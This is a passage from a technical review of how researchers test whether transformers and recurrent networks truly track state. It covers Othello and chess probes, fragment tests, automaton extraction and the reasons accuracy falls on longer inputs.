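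Maar had more success with attention. Most heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's, and they seem to copy the colours of discs from the boards decoded at those moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network represented a disc as white at move 18, but at move 19 attention corrected it to black because a move three turns earlier had flipped it. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the colours decoded after the real attention layers for 82% of occupied squares.

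If this is roughly right, the network starts from an approximate earlier board and corrects it, rather than working out each disc from separate rules alone. That would be closer to updating a state, but the result can still be wrong.

### What chess adds

Chess networks provide a harder test of whether a decoded board matters. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, then attacked them with an opponent that played White and made only legal moves. An attack succeeded if the network ever replied with an illegal move.

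None of the 24 networks was sound. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against two networks trained on ten million random games. One learned only to predict moves, and the other also learned to make the board readable by a linear probe.

| How White chose its moves | Moves only | Moves and board |
|---|---|---|
| The legal move the network thought most likely | 17% | 19% |
| A random legal move | 67% | 70% |
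| The move that made the decoded board least accurate | 54% | 53% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97% | 98% |

Training a network to make the board readable didn't make the network any harder to defeat. The third row is more surprising, because making the decoded board less accurate caused fewer illegal moves than random play did. It should have caused more if the network used that board to choose its moves. The same was true for all 12 networks trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks.

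But their probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probes' error rate rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. A chess network could likewise use a representation of the board in its middle layers that a probe on the last layer reads poorly, so the result doesn't contradict the intervention results from Othello-GPT.

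A network that tracks the board correctly could still make an illegal move if it misapplies the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a transformer's use of the rules separately by giving it the chess position instead of the moves leading to it. Its moves were all legal in ordinary positions, 96% to 99.6% legal in most kinds of unfamiliar position, and 90% legal on boards with up to 15 white knights. A transformer can therefore apply the rules to boards unlike those in its training data, which agrees with the results of the edits to impossible Othello boards. Because the network was given each position, its success doesn't show that it could track a game from the moves.

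The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues note that an Othello network trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random games, can predict different moves for the same board depending on how the game reached it.

The two readings of Othello-GPT are partly about different things. The edits strongly support the claim that an internal board controls the network's moves. The neuron studies give reasonable but incomplete support to the claim that the network assembles this board from approximate parts. Both claims could be true, and neither requires the board to be correct after every legal sequence of moves, as strict tracking does.

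The probe results fall short of that standard too. At 99.6% accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be correct only 77% of the time if the errors were independent (0.996⁶⁴). Errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher, and some may come from the probe rather than the network. But even a very accurate probe is consistent with a network that often represents the board slightly wrong while almost always predicting a legal move.

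## What do tests on fragments of the input reveal?

Probes and patches need access to a network's activations, but a researcher can also learn a lot from the network's answers alone by choosing inputs on which different rules give different answers. Fragment analysis compares the network's answers on prefixes, suffixes, substrings and edited pieces of an input with the answers that the true rule and each candidate heuristic predict. The name isn't settled, and researchers use terms such as "perturbation analysis" and "sequence compression". Some combine these tests with patching.

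The researcher first lists the heuristics that a network might have learned, then cuts or edits inputs until the heuristics give answers that differ from the true state and, if possible, from each other. The researcher then runs the network on these inputs and counts how often its answers, especially the wrong ones, match those of each heuristic.

For the cup game, a short list might contain four predictors:

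- The full-history predictor applies every swap in order.
- The suffix-only predictor applies the last two swaps to ABC and ignores the others.
- The order-blind predictor counts the swaps of each kind and lets pairs of the same kind cancel, wherever they occur. If one of each kind is left over, it applies the left-middle swap before the middle-right one.
- The parity-only predictor works out whether the arrangement is even or odd and guesses among the three that remain.

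The table shows their answers on one game and four edited versions of it.

| Swaps | Edit | Full history | Suffix only | Order-blind | Parity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM, MR, LM, MR | None | CAB | BCA | ABC | ABC, BCA or CAB |
| LM, MR, LM | Last swap removed | CBA | CAB | ACB | ACB, BAC or CBA |
| MR, LM, MR | First swap removed | CBA | BCA | BAC | ACB, BAC or CBA |
| MR, LM, MR, LM | Order reversed | BCA | CAB | ABC | ABC, BCA or CAB |
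| LM, LM, MR, MR | Middle swaps exchanged | ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC, BCA or CAB |

Exchanging the middle swaps doesn't help here, because three of the predictors give the same answer. Removing one swap is a good test for the suffix-only predictor. That predictor applies two swaps, which always produce an even arrangement, so it is wrong on every game with an odd number of swaps. Distinguishing the order-blind predictor from the parity-only one takes several inputs, because both always get the parity right. The parity-only predictor has a 1 in 3 chance of matching the order-blind answer on each input, so its chance of matching on five in a row is 1 in 243.

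Overall accuracy is much less informative. Of the 16 possible games of four swaps, the suffix-only predictor gets 8 right and the order-blind predictor gets 10. A network that scores about 60% could be ignoring the order, or tracking the cups properly but making frequent mistakes.

### A precedent in psychology

Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before it arose with transformers. In an artificial grammar experiment, participants study letter strings that follow the rules of a small finite-state machine, then judge whether new strings follow them too. *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia* reports that participants are usually about 60% to 80% accurate, although they can't state the rules. *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning* recounts that researchers at first took this as evidence that people had unconsciously worked out the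 grammar.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suggested that people were answering the easier question of whether a string contains only familiar pairs of letters. Some participants studied whole strings, and others studied only a list of the letter pairs in them. The list contained too little information to work out complex rules, yet the two groups' judgments did not differ. According to *A critical reappraisal of the evidence for unconscious abstraction of deterministic rules*, judgments were extremely poor when letter pairs weren't enough to identify the ungrammatical strings.

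The string "ababab" is one such test for the (abab)* language described earlier. It contains only the permitted pairs ab and ba, and it starts and ends with the right letters, but it isn't a whole number of repeats of abab. Someone who knew only the permitted pairs and the first and last letters would accept it. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* cites several studies in which such knowledge was enough to explain people's judgments.

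The dispute continued over transfer tasks, in which the test strings follow the same grammar but use different letters, so familiar letter pairs don't help. In *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, a reply to critics, Perruchet and Pacteau accepted that success on transfer tasks may involve real abstraction. But they argued that people might be abstracting consciously during the test rather than unconsciously while studying.

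In work on networks, the direct counterpart of the group that studied only letter pairs is a baseline that receives only the information a heuristic needs. If the baseline scores as well as the network, the test can't show that the network learned anything more than the heuristic.

### Answers that depend on the last few relations

A suffix heuristic misled Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, a study of looped transformers, which make several passes through the same layers. The networks had to follow chains of relations, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". The state is the person or thing reached so far, and each relation leads to another. In an early version of the experiment, networks trained on chains of up to 40 relations also did well on chains of 80.

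Kohli and colleagues ran a network on a chain of 60 relations and replaced its activations, one location at a time, with those from a random chain of the same length. They measured how much each replacement changed the network's preference for the correct answer. The large changes came mostly from replacements at the last few relations, so the network was inferring the answer from those.

This works if different starting points lead to the same person. Suppose Cy is the boss of Ann and Bo, and Ann is the boss of Cy and Di. If Ann and Cy both have Bo as their neighbour, every chain that ends in "boss, neighbour" leads to Bo, whoever it started with. Each relation that leads from several people to the same one removes some of the starting person's influence on the answer, and over a long chain almost none may be left.

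The suffix rule was therefore often right on this dataset. So replacing the first 50 relations in an input and checking whether the network's answer changed would have revealed little, because the true answer would usually have stayed the same too.

Kohli and colleagues instead changed the dataset, making each of 10 relations a random permutation of 200 entities. As with the cup swaps, the last few relations alone then don't rule out any answer. A network trained on this dataset with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 relations, and it could handle up to 24 when allowed more passes during testing. These chains are much shorter than the ones the earlier networks handled, which supports the idea that those networks depended on the suffix. This extra evidence is useful because the published patching map covers only one chain.

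### Histories that lead to the same state

The cup sequences LM, MR, LM and MR, LM, MR both lead to CBA. A network that tracks the state must therefore give the same answers after both whenever the same swaps follow. A researcher can check this without knowing which heuristic to look for, and the check detects both the suffix-only and order-blind predictors.

The parity-only predictor passes this same-state test, because two histories that lead to the same arrangement also have the same parity. To detect it, a test must check whether the network treats histories differently when they lead to different arrangements of the same parity, such as CAB and BCA.

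Sometimes two states give different answers only after more input. If the question is whether the cups are back at ABC, the answer is no for both BAC and ACB. After one more left-middle swap, BAC becomes ABC and ACB becomes CAB, so the answers differ. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two distinct states of an automaton with no redundant states, some further input leads to different answers.

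Vafa, Chen and colleagues built both tests on this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They use a version of Connect-4 that continues until the board is full to illustrate why predicting legal next moves isn't enough. The board has seven columns, and the state is the number of discs in each. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards, even though it keeps no record of the game.

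Their scores compare the continuations that are legal with the ones a network accepts. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. D is the set of continuations that are legal after one history but not after another, and B contains the members of D that don't begin with a shorter member of D. D′ and B′ are defined the same way, but with the continuations the network accepts in place of the legal ones.

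precision = |B′ ∩ D| / |B′|

recall = |B ∩ D′| / |B|

If both histories lead to the same state, D is empty, so the precision for that pair is 1 if the network shows no difference and 0 if it shows even one. This makes the same-state test strict. A pair can fail because a single step has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds and other rules for accepting a continuation.

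They applied the scores to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One training set contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Same-state precision | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
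|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks almost always distinguished different states, but when two routes led to the same state, it allowed different continuations half of the time. Yet a probe could read the current intersection from the network 99% of the time. A network can therefore represent the state readably while other traces of the history still affect its output. This is another reason for caution about the decoded Othello boards.

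The low scores had practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid journeys from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. Every journey from the network trained on random walks was still valid at 10%.

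Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the errors were random. They reconstructed a street map from the directions given by the network trained on random walks, and the map contained streets pointing in impossible directions. They then reconstructed a second map from correct journeys in which they had randomly altered turns at the network's error rate. The second map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

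The same tests found a difference between two Othello networks that had scored similarly on legal moves and probes. The network trained on random games did well on both tests, but for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the one trained on championship games allowed different moves after each opening. This strengthens the case that the random-games network's move predictions depend on the board, although the tests compare only the moves it allows and don't check every square.

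Vafa and colleagues also tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seating plans still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a same-state precision of only 0.21. A version of Qwen 1.5 scored highest on that measure, at 0.53.

### Extracting a whole machine

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, uses the same idea to build a complete automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string is valid, and an equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a string on which the automaton fails.

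Suppose the valid strings repeat "01" any number of times, including zero. L* records whether each prefix becomes a valid string after various continuations.

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Valid | Invalid |
| 0 | Invalid | Valid |
| 1 | Invalid | Invalid |

All three rows differ, so L* gives each prefix its own state. The prefix 1 leads to a reject state because no continuation can make the string valid. Prefixes with identical rows would share a state until L* added a continuation that separates them, after a counterexample.

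A trained network can answer membership queries directly, but equivalence queries are harder because nobody can check every string. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, look for counterexamples by grouping the network's activations into states and comparing the result with the proposed automaton. They stop after 30 seconds, so the extracted automaton is not proven to match the network.

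The extraction method showed that some one-layer transformers had learned to predict which symbols could come next without checking that everything earlier was valid. When the researchers trained transformers only on valid repetitions of "01", the extracted machine had two states instead of three. It had no reject state, and an invalid symbol left the state unchanged. After an initial 1, for example, the network continued as if the 1 weren't there.

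The usual score did not reveal this because it measures only whether a network detects the first invalid symbol. By that measure, the transformers were perfect on random strings of about 100 symbols. When Adriaensen and Maene scored the predictions at every position, the transformers got 0.045 out of 1. The transformers' agreement with the two-state machine on the same kind of strings was 1.000.

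Comparing the extracted machine with the network is essential. For parity, extraction returned the correct two-state machine from two of the three transformers, yet on average the three judged only about half of long random strings correctly. The extracted machine described the transformers' behavior on short strings but was much more accurate than they were on long ones.

Adriaensen and Maene also used the structure of the machines to look for failures. One transformer learned to track a position on a row of three squares, where 0 means a step to the right and 1 a step to the left. Two zeros in a row always lead to the right-hand end and two ones to the left-hand end, so either pair resets the position. The transformer attended mainly to the current symbol and the two before it, which suggests that it relied on these resets. It failed on a long string of alternating zeros and ones, which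 contains no such pair.

### Rebuilding a shortcut from its mistakes

Researchers can also run fragment tests by cutting and editing what a network has already output. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023; not the group that ran the LEGO experiments) trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. The calculation runs from right to left, and its state is a single bit, the carry. Each 1 becomes 0 and the carry moves left until it reaches the first 0, which becomes 1 and ends the carry. For example, 1011 becomes 1100.

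The researchers interrupted a network while it wrote its answer from left to right. When they changed some of the digits it had already written, it could still complete the rest correctly. But when they changed the position label of the digit just before the point where the carry stops, the network immediately began writing a 1 followed by zeros. It evidently relied more on position than on the digits.

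Zhang and colleagues reconstructed a rule from such edits. The network copies the leading digits up to a position it computes from the input, writes a 1, and fills the rest with zeros. For 1011, it copies the first 1, writes another 1, and adds two zeros. The rule is correct whenever the number contains a 0 for the carry to stop at.

A number such as 111 has no 0, and the correct answer, 1000, has an extra digit. The rule should therefore fail on numbers that consist entirely of ones, and the network failed on all of them. It usually stopped one zero too early, and this error accounted for 91% of all its failures. The largest training set covered the numbers from 1 to 131,072, and only 17 of those consist entirely of ones, so the rule was almost always right in training.

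This is strong evidence for the reconstructed rule, because the rule identifies a whole class of failures. The evidence is a little weaker on the form of the error, because the rule doesn't predict what the network will write when it has nowhere to begin, and Zhang and colleagues explained the missing zero partly by looking at the wrong answers. The rule also doesn't describe every network trained on the task, since those trained with a lower learning rate followed it less consistently on longer numbers.

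When the digits came in the opposite order, the network learned a different method. It wrote zeros until it had written a 1, then copied the remaining digits. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing a zero in the unfinished answer to a 1. In about 93% of cases, the network switched at that point and copied the rest without error.

### Order-blind baselines and held-out pairs

An order-blind baseline is a model that receives only the count of each symbol. If it can solve a task, the task doesn't require attention to order, so researchers can use it to check a task before drawing conclusions about a network. Lee (2026), in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, trained such a baseline on two small tasks. It scored 100% on the task where order didn't matter and 16% on the one where it did, about chance for six possible answers.

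Lee's main test also tries to rule out the possibility that the network memorised the effects of pairs of neighbouring updates. The task is equivalent to tracking two separate rows of three cups, which gives 36 states, with two possible updates for each row. Lee chose one update from each row and never put the two next to each other in training, but every test sequence contained them side by side in both orders. A network that had memorised the effect of each neighbouring pair in training would have nothing stored for these.

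Lee designed a recurrent model that trained on sequences of eight moves and then gave the correct final state for all 250 test sequences of 1,048,576 moves. A GRU (a standard recurrent network), a state-space model and a model that ignores order each scored no more than 2.4% at that length, where chance was 2.8%. Because the order of moves in different rows doesn't affect the result, Lee repeated the test with pairs from the same row, where order does matter, and got similar scores.

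Lee's model couldn't have succeeded with only a lookup table of neighbouring pairs. The failure of the baselines is much less informative, because they had only 200 training sequences and lacked some of the training signals that Lee's model received. They were also near chance on the six-answer task, so they may have been unable to learn any task of this kind from so little data. Training them with and without the held-out pairs would show whether leaving out those pairs caused the failure. Lee doesn't disclose how the successful model represents its state, which makes the result hard for others to check.

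### A wrong rule or an unfamiliar input?

The main weakness of fragment analysis is that a fragment may be unlike anything in training. A network trained only on games of 100 swaps may fail on a game of three swaps because the game is short, even if it tracks the cups perfectly at the usual length. Held-out pairs have the same problem because they are deliberately excluded from training, so a network could fail on them without having memorised any other pairs.

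Prefixes are safer to test on than suffixes. If the training data include a label for every position, the network has in effect trained on every prefix, as Adriaensen and Maene point out. A suffix may not be a valid input on its own. Any series of swaps is a valid cup game, but the second half of an Othello game is usually illegal from the opening position.

Psychologists control for the familiarity of a string's pieces by measuring it. *Implicit structured sequence learning* gives every test string a chunk strength, based on how often its two- and three-letter pieces occur in the strings that participants studied. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* uses four kinds of test string, grammatical and ungrammatical, each with either common or rare pieces. People who accept the ungrammatical strings with common pieces and reject the grammatical ones with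 rare pieces are judging by familiarity. *Procedural or declarative deficit in adults with developmental dyslexia?* adds strings from the study phase, which people can also judge correctly by remembering them whole.

In the cup game, a single edit can remove the problem almost completely. In a game of the usual length, the edit exchanges a left-middle (LM) swap with a middle-right (MR) swap that comes directly after it, at some point before the last two swaps. For example, exchanging the first two swaps in LM, MR, LM, MR gives MR, LM, LM, MR and changes the true result from CAB to ABC.

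The true result always changes, because the two orders never have the same effect. The suffix-only and order-blind predictors give the same answers as before, and the parity stays the same. If the training games consisted of random swaps with both kinds equally likely, the edited game is as probable as the original. A network that gives the same answer to both games must therefore be wrong on at least one, and not because the edited game is less familiar.

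When such an edit isn't possible, the pattern of errors can help show whether the network is using a heuristic. Unfamiliar input alone gives no reason to expect the particular mistakes that a heuristic predicts, such as the graph network always answering "connected" on cycles.

Another control is to train a different architecture on the same data and test it on the same fragments. In the flip-flop experiments described earlier, an LSTM made no errors on the unusual sequences where the transformers failed, so the training data was enough to learn to solve them. This doesn't show what the transformers computed, and which inputs are unfamiliar to a network may also depend on its architecture.

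## Why does accuracy fall as inputs get longer?

Networks that score well at the training length usually do worse on longer inputs. Accuracy can fall for at least six reasons, and most of them can also affect a network that computes the true state, so a drop alone does not show that a network never tracked the state. The table shows the curve that each cause tends to produce by itself, though several causes may affect a real network at once.

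| Cause | Accuracy as the input grows |
|---|---|
| A heuristic agrees with the true state less often | Levels off or falls to chance, depending on the task |
| Small errors accumulate | Falls smoothly towards chance |
| The network runs out of layers | Stays high up to a fixed length, then drops |
| The solution depends on position or length | Stays high up to the training length, then drops |
| Attention selects the wrong item | Falls irregularly as distracting items increase |
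| The memory drifts | Stays high for a while, then drops |

### When a heuristic stops agreeing with the truth

A network that applies the same heuristic at every length can still lose accuracy, because the heuristic may match the true state less often on longer inputs. On the reset task described earlier, with a reset probability of 0.2, the accuracy of a network that reads only the last 20 inputs drops slightly, to 99.4%, and then stays there as inputs get longer.

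The same rule does much worse on the cup game. A network that applies only the last 20 swaps to ABC is right on every game of 20 swaps and wrong on every game of 21, because the swap it ignores always changes the arrangement. With 22 swaps, it is right only when the two ignored swaps are the same and cancel, which happens half the time. With 24, it is right three-eighths of the time. Averaged over odd and even lengths, its accuracy soon settles at one in six, the same as random guessing.

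Accuracy doesn't fall as far when a heuristic gets part of the state right. With three cups, a network that no longer tracks their exact order but still tracks the parity of the permutation gives the right arrangement one time in three, compared with one in six for random guessing. In the permutation experiments of Li and colleagues, the networks that relied on parity still computed it correctly at lengths where they no longer got the exact state right. A heuristic can even become more accurate as inputs get longer, as bracket counting does on random strings.

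### When small errors accumulate

A network can follow the right method and still make occasional mistakes. Suppose it performs a two-state task, such as tracking parity, and each update goes wrong with probability e. A second mistake cancels the first, so the final state is correct whenever the number of mistakes is even.

Let p be the probability that the network has the right state before an update. Afterwards, the probability is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The update therefore multiplies the distance between p and 1/2 by 1 − 2e. The network starts in the right state, at a distance of 1/2, so after T updates its accuracy is

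1/2 + 1/2 (1 − 2e)^T

The probability that it has made no mistake at all is lower:

(1 − e)^T

The table compares the two for an error rate of one in a thousand.

| Updates | Correct final state | No mistake at any step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 56.8% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 0.005% |

After 1,000 updates, the network has made at least one mistake in 63% of cases, but its final answer is wrong in only 43%. Checking only the final state therefore gives a higher accuracy than requiring every step to be correct.

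A later mistake is less likely to cancel an earlier one when there are more states. If a model makes a mistake on 0.1% of updates in a permutation task, and each mistake is equally likely to lead to any of the wrong states, its accuracy after 1,000 updates is about 42% with six states and 37% with 120.

Accuracy eventually stops falling if later inputs erase earlier errors. In the reset task, a network with the same error rate levels off at about 99.5% accuracy, because each reset removes any earlier mistake. The network that reads only the last 20 inputs has almost the same accuracy, 99.4%, even though it doesn't use most of the updates that the first network tracks.

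An associative scan uses fewer rounds than step-by-step tracking, but it still has to combine n − 1 pairs correctly to find the final state after n permutations. A single mistake changes the result. If each combination is as error-prone as a single update, the scan loses accuracy about as fast as step-by-step tracking.

These formulas assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, give a version that doesn't. Let hₖ be the probability of a mistake at step k, given that all earlier steps were correct. The probability of getting through K steps without a mistake is then

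(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K)

If hₖ rises with k, or with the length of the whole input, accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate would predict.

### When the network runs out of layers

A six-layer network that relies on a scan can combine at most 64 updates, so its accuracy on permutation tasks should drop straight to chance beyond that length.

Averaging accuracy over all positions can hide this sudden drop. Suppose the network tracks five objects perfectly for 64 updates and then guesses among the 120 possible states. Its average accuracy is about 50% on inputs of 128 updates, 26% on 256 and 11% on 640. This looks like a gradual decline, although the network's accuracy drops only once, after the 64th update.

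*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill, 2025) showed that logarithmic depth is enough even without a separate construction for each input length. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that an entity-tracking task with n changes requires log n + 1 layers.

*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) tests whether trained networks follow this pattern. It reports the longest sequence on which networks of different depths tracked even permutations of five objects with over 90% accuracy, after training on sequences of up to 128 permutations. As the number of layers in the transformer rose from one to eight, this length increased roughly as the theory predicts.

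This is good evidence for a limit on depth, because the test lengths were not new to the networks. It is weaker for the deepest networks, because the published plot omits those with more than four layers that did no better than shallower ones. Two linear recurrent models also stopped improving at four or five layers, and the paper does not settle why.

More depth doesn't guarantee exact answers. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes a looped transformer that makes one pass through its layers for every symbol, so its depth grows with the input. On the five-object problem, the model got 68.2% of 40-symbol strings exactly right, but none of the 1,000-symbol strings. An error rate of just under 1% per symbol would be enough to cause this drop.

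### When the solution depends on position or length

A network may learn the right updates but mix the state with information about the current position in the sequence. On longer inputs, this position information takes values that never occurred in training, which can make the updates fail.

One reason a network might keep such information is that language models usually have to predict where a text ends, by producing a special end token. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs that had to predict an end token with LSTMs that didn't. They trained both to predict properly nested strings with two kinds of bracket and a limit on nesting depth. The state is the list of brackets still open.

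When brackets could nest up to four deep, the training strings had 88 to 116 symbols and the test strings had 950 to 1,050. At other nesting limits, the test strings were also about ten times longer than the training strings. At each point where a bracket could close, Newman and colleagues checked whether the network gave the correct kind of closing bracket more than 80% of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets. They then averaged the results over different distances between the opening and closing brackets.

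| Nesting limit | With end token | Without end token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

All the networks had perfect accuracy at the training lengths. The test didn't measure whether a network would have stopped at the right place, so the lower scores on longer inputs can't be due simply to ending strings too early.

The researchers then plotted the activations and found clusters that corresponded to the list of open brackets. In the networks with an end token, these clusters were stretched into what Newman and colleagues call length manifolds, and the activations moved from one end of a cluster to the other as the string went on. On longer strings, the activations went past the ends of the clusters, where the networks made more mistakes moving from one state to the next.

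The comparison clearly shows that the end token made longer strings harder for these networks. The explanation based on stretched clusters is plausible, but it depends on plots rather than experiments that changed the activations. The effect also varies with the task. When translating commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions, networks with an end token did up to 40% worse. Leaving out the token helped less consistently in German-to-English translation.

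Transformers can also show a dependence on length even on inputs no longer than those in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to learn parity for all lengths up to a maximum. The table gives these numbers for networks trained with a label at every step. The researchers counted a network type as successful if at least one of 15 training runs succeeded.

| Maximum length | Transformer | LSTM |
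|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 4 |
| 10 | 313 | 4 |
| 20 | about 2,000 | 2 |
| 30 | about 11,700 | 2 |

Longer sequences give the LSTM more labels per example, and it can use all of them to learn the same update. The transformer needs far more data as the maximum length increases, which suggests that it doesn't learn one rule and apply it everywhere.

To test this more directly, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the cost of learning many lengths together with the cost of learning each one separately. Let Nₙ be the number of examples needed to learn length n by itself, and N_joint the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L with one network. The sharing factor is

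κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

κ is greater than 1 if examples of one length help the network learn the others. A value near 1 suggests that the network learns each length independently. If κ is below 1, the lengths interfere with each other, and training a separate network for each would take less data.

For addition modulo 5 with up to 10 numbers, transformers had a sharing factor of about 1 or less in every format, and only 0.28 with a chain of thought. A transformer could learn sums of exactly 10 numbers from about 30 examples, but needed about 1,100 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10. Recurrent networks had sharing factors well above 1 when they learned from final answers or from labels lined up with the inputs. The pattern was similar for permutations of five objects.

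Ebrahimi and colleagues tested transformers and LSTMs at twice the maximum training length. The transformers were near chance in every setting. LSTMs with labels aligned with the inputs were almost always perfect on sums with up to 20 possible values, but LSTMs failed when they had to write out the running totals after reading the whole input. A recurrent design therefore doesn't guarantee length generalization if the answer format doesn't match how the network stores the state.

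The transformers may simply have failed at twice the training length because they were based on GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, so the vectors for later positions were untrained. The sharing factor avoids this problem because it uses only lengths that occur in training. But it measures only the amount of data, so it can't prove that a transformer has a separate circuit for each length. A scan, like the one Li and colleagues found in their permutation networks, uses the same layers for every length it can cover.

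### When attention selects the wrong item

In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the flip-flop task, which only requires attending to the latest write, but the models still made rare errors. The training sequences had 512 symbols (256 instructions, each paired with a bit), and 80% of the instructions were "ignore". One set of test sequences had 98% "ignore" instructions and another had 10%.

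These proportions change how far back the network has to look. The probability that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is about 1 in 38,000 in the training sequences (0.9¹⁰⁰) and 37% in the sparse test (0.99¹⁰⁰). The researchers trained 10,625 transformers with many different settings. Of the changes they tried, only adding the unusual sequences to the training data reliably removed the errors. The LSTMs made no errors and needed only a twentieth of the data and training steps.

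The transformers were using more than the last few symbols. They were mostly right on the sparse sequences, where a model that used only the last few symbols would be close to guessing most of the time. Ignoring earlier symbols also wouldn't explain the errors on the dense sequences, where the latest write is usually close by.

Liu and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms. The first is that attention becomes diluted. Attention gives each item a weight that depends on its score, and all the weights add up to 1. Suppose the latest write scores higher than every other item by Δ, and all the others have the same score. With T items in total, its weight is

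e^Δ / (e^Δ + T − 1)

For Δ = 8, the weight is 97% with 100 items, 75% with 1,000 and 23% with 10,000 (e here is 2.718…, not the error rate). As the input grows, less of the needed bit reaches later layers, even though the write still has the highest score.

Attention can also concentrate on the wrong position. To find the latest write, it has to favor writes over other instructions and later positions over earlier ones. Liu and colleagues proved, for a simplified one-layer model, that attention can concentrate on the wrong position unless the weights for these two preferences meet an exact condition. Attention may select correctly at early positions and fail at later ones. They also found such errors in trained networks whose attention was too sharp for dilution to be the cause.

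Neither mechanism predicts a specific decay curve. Error rates in the 2023 experiments varied greatly between training runs, and even between points in the same run. An average over several networks could therefore look smooth even if no single network's curve is.

A tester can separate the effect of distance from that of total length by placing the last write just before the final read in a very long sequence. If the network still fails, the distance to the write can't be the reason, and dilution or an unfamiliar position becomes more likely.

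### When the memory drifts

In a recurrent network, each state corresponds to a region of possible values of the memory vector. Small inaccuracies can gradually move the vector into another state's region, so that the network reads the wrong state. Lan and colleagues' aⁿbⁿ network failed similarly when its counter didn't quite reach the required value.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) explain in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* why linear recurrent models, which they call affine, are especially vulnerable.

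Suppose a model stores the two states of a parity task as 1 and −1, and an input of 1 reverses the sign. If a small error has changed the stored value from 1 to 0.9, one such input changes it to −0.9 and a second changes it back to 0.9, so the error remains.

No other affine update can correct the error without also changing the states. After two flips, the combined update has the form ah + b. It must send 1 to 1 and −1 to −1, which is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0, so it also leaves every value in between unchanged. Chung and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of states, if a series of inputs returns every state to itself, an exact affine model must leave errors unchanged in the directions that separate the states.

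A nonlinear update can remove the error by sending both 1 and 0.9 almost exactly to −1. Chung and colleagues call such models state-dependent because the effect of an error depends on the current memory as well as the input.

New errors then add to the old ones in an affine model. If the states are a distance M apart and the memory moves by η in the same direction at each step, it reaches the halfway point after about

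T = M / (2η)

steps. With M = 2 and η = 0.01, this happens after 100 steps. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel and take about 10,000 steps to cover the same distance. In either case, the network may answer perfectly for a long time before its accuracy drops.

Chung and colleagues trained recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. They reported the longest tested length at which accuracy was at least 90%, taking the best result from several settings and starting weights. The table shows results for some of the one-layer models. A dash means the model didn't learn the training lengths.

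| Model | Update | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | – | – | – |
| Mamba-3 | Affine | 200 | 100 | – |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Token-gated RNN | Affine | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Affine | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| tanh RNN | State-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | State-dependent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

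The difference between the groups is clear but not absolute, because the token-gated network with two layers also reached 1,000 on the three-object task. Parity is a particularly weak test of error correction. An error that only changes sign at each flip can stay small enough for the network to read the right state, so a model that reaches 1,000 on parity may still be unable to correct errors.

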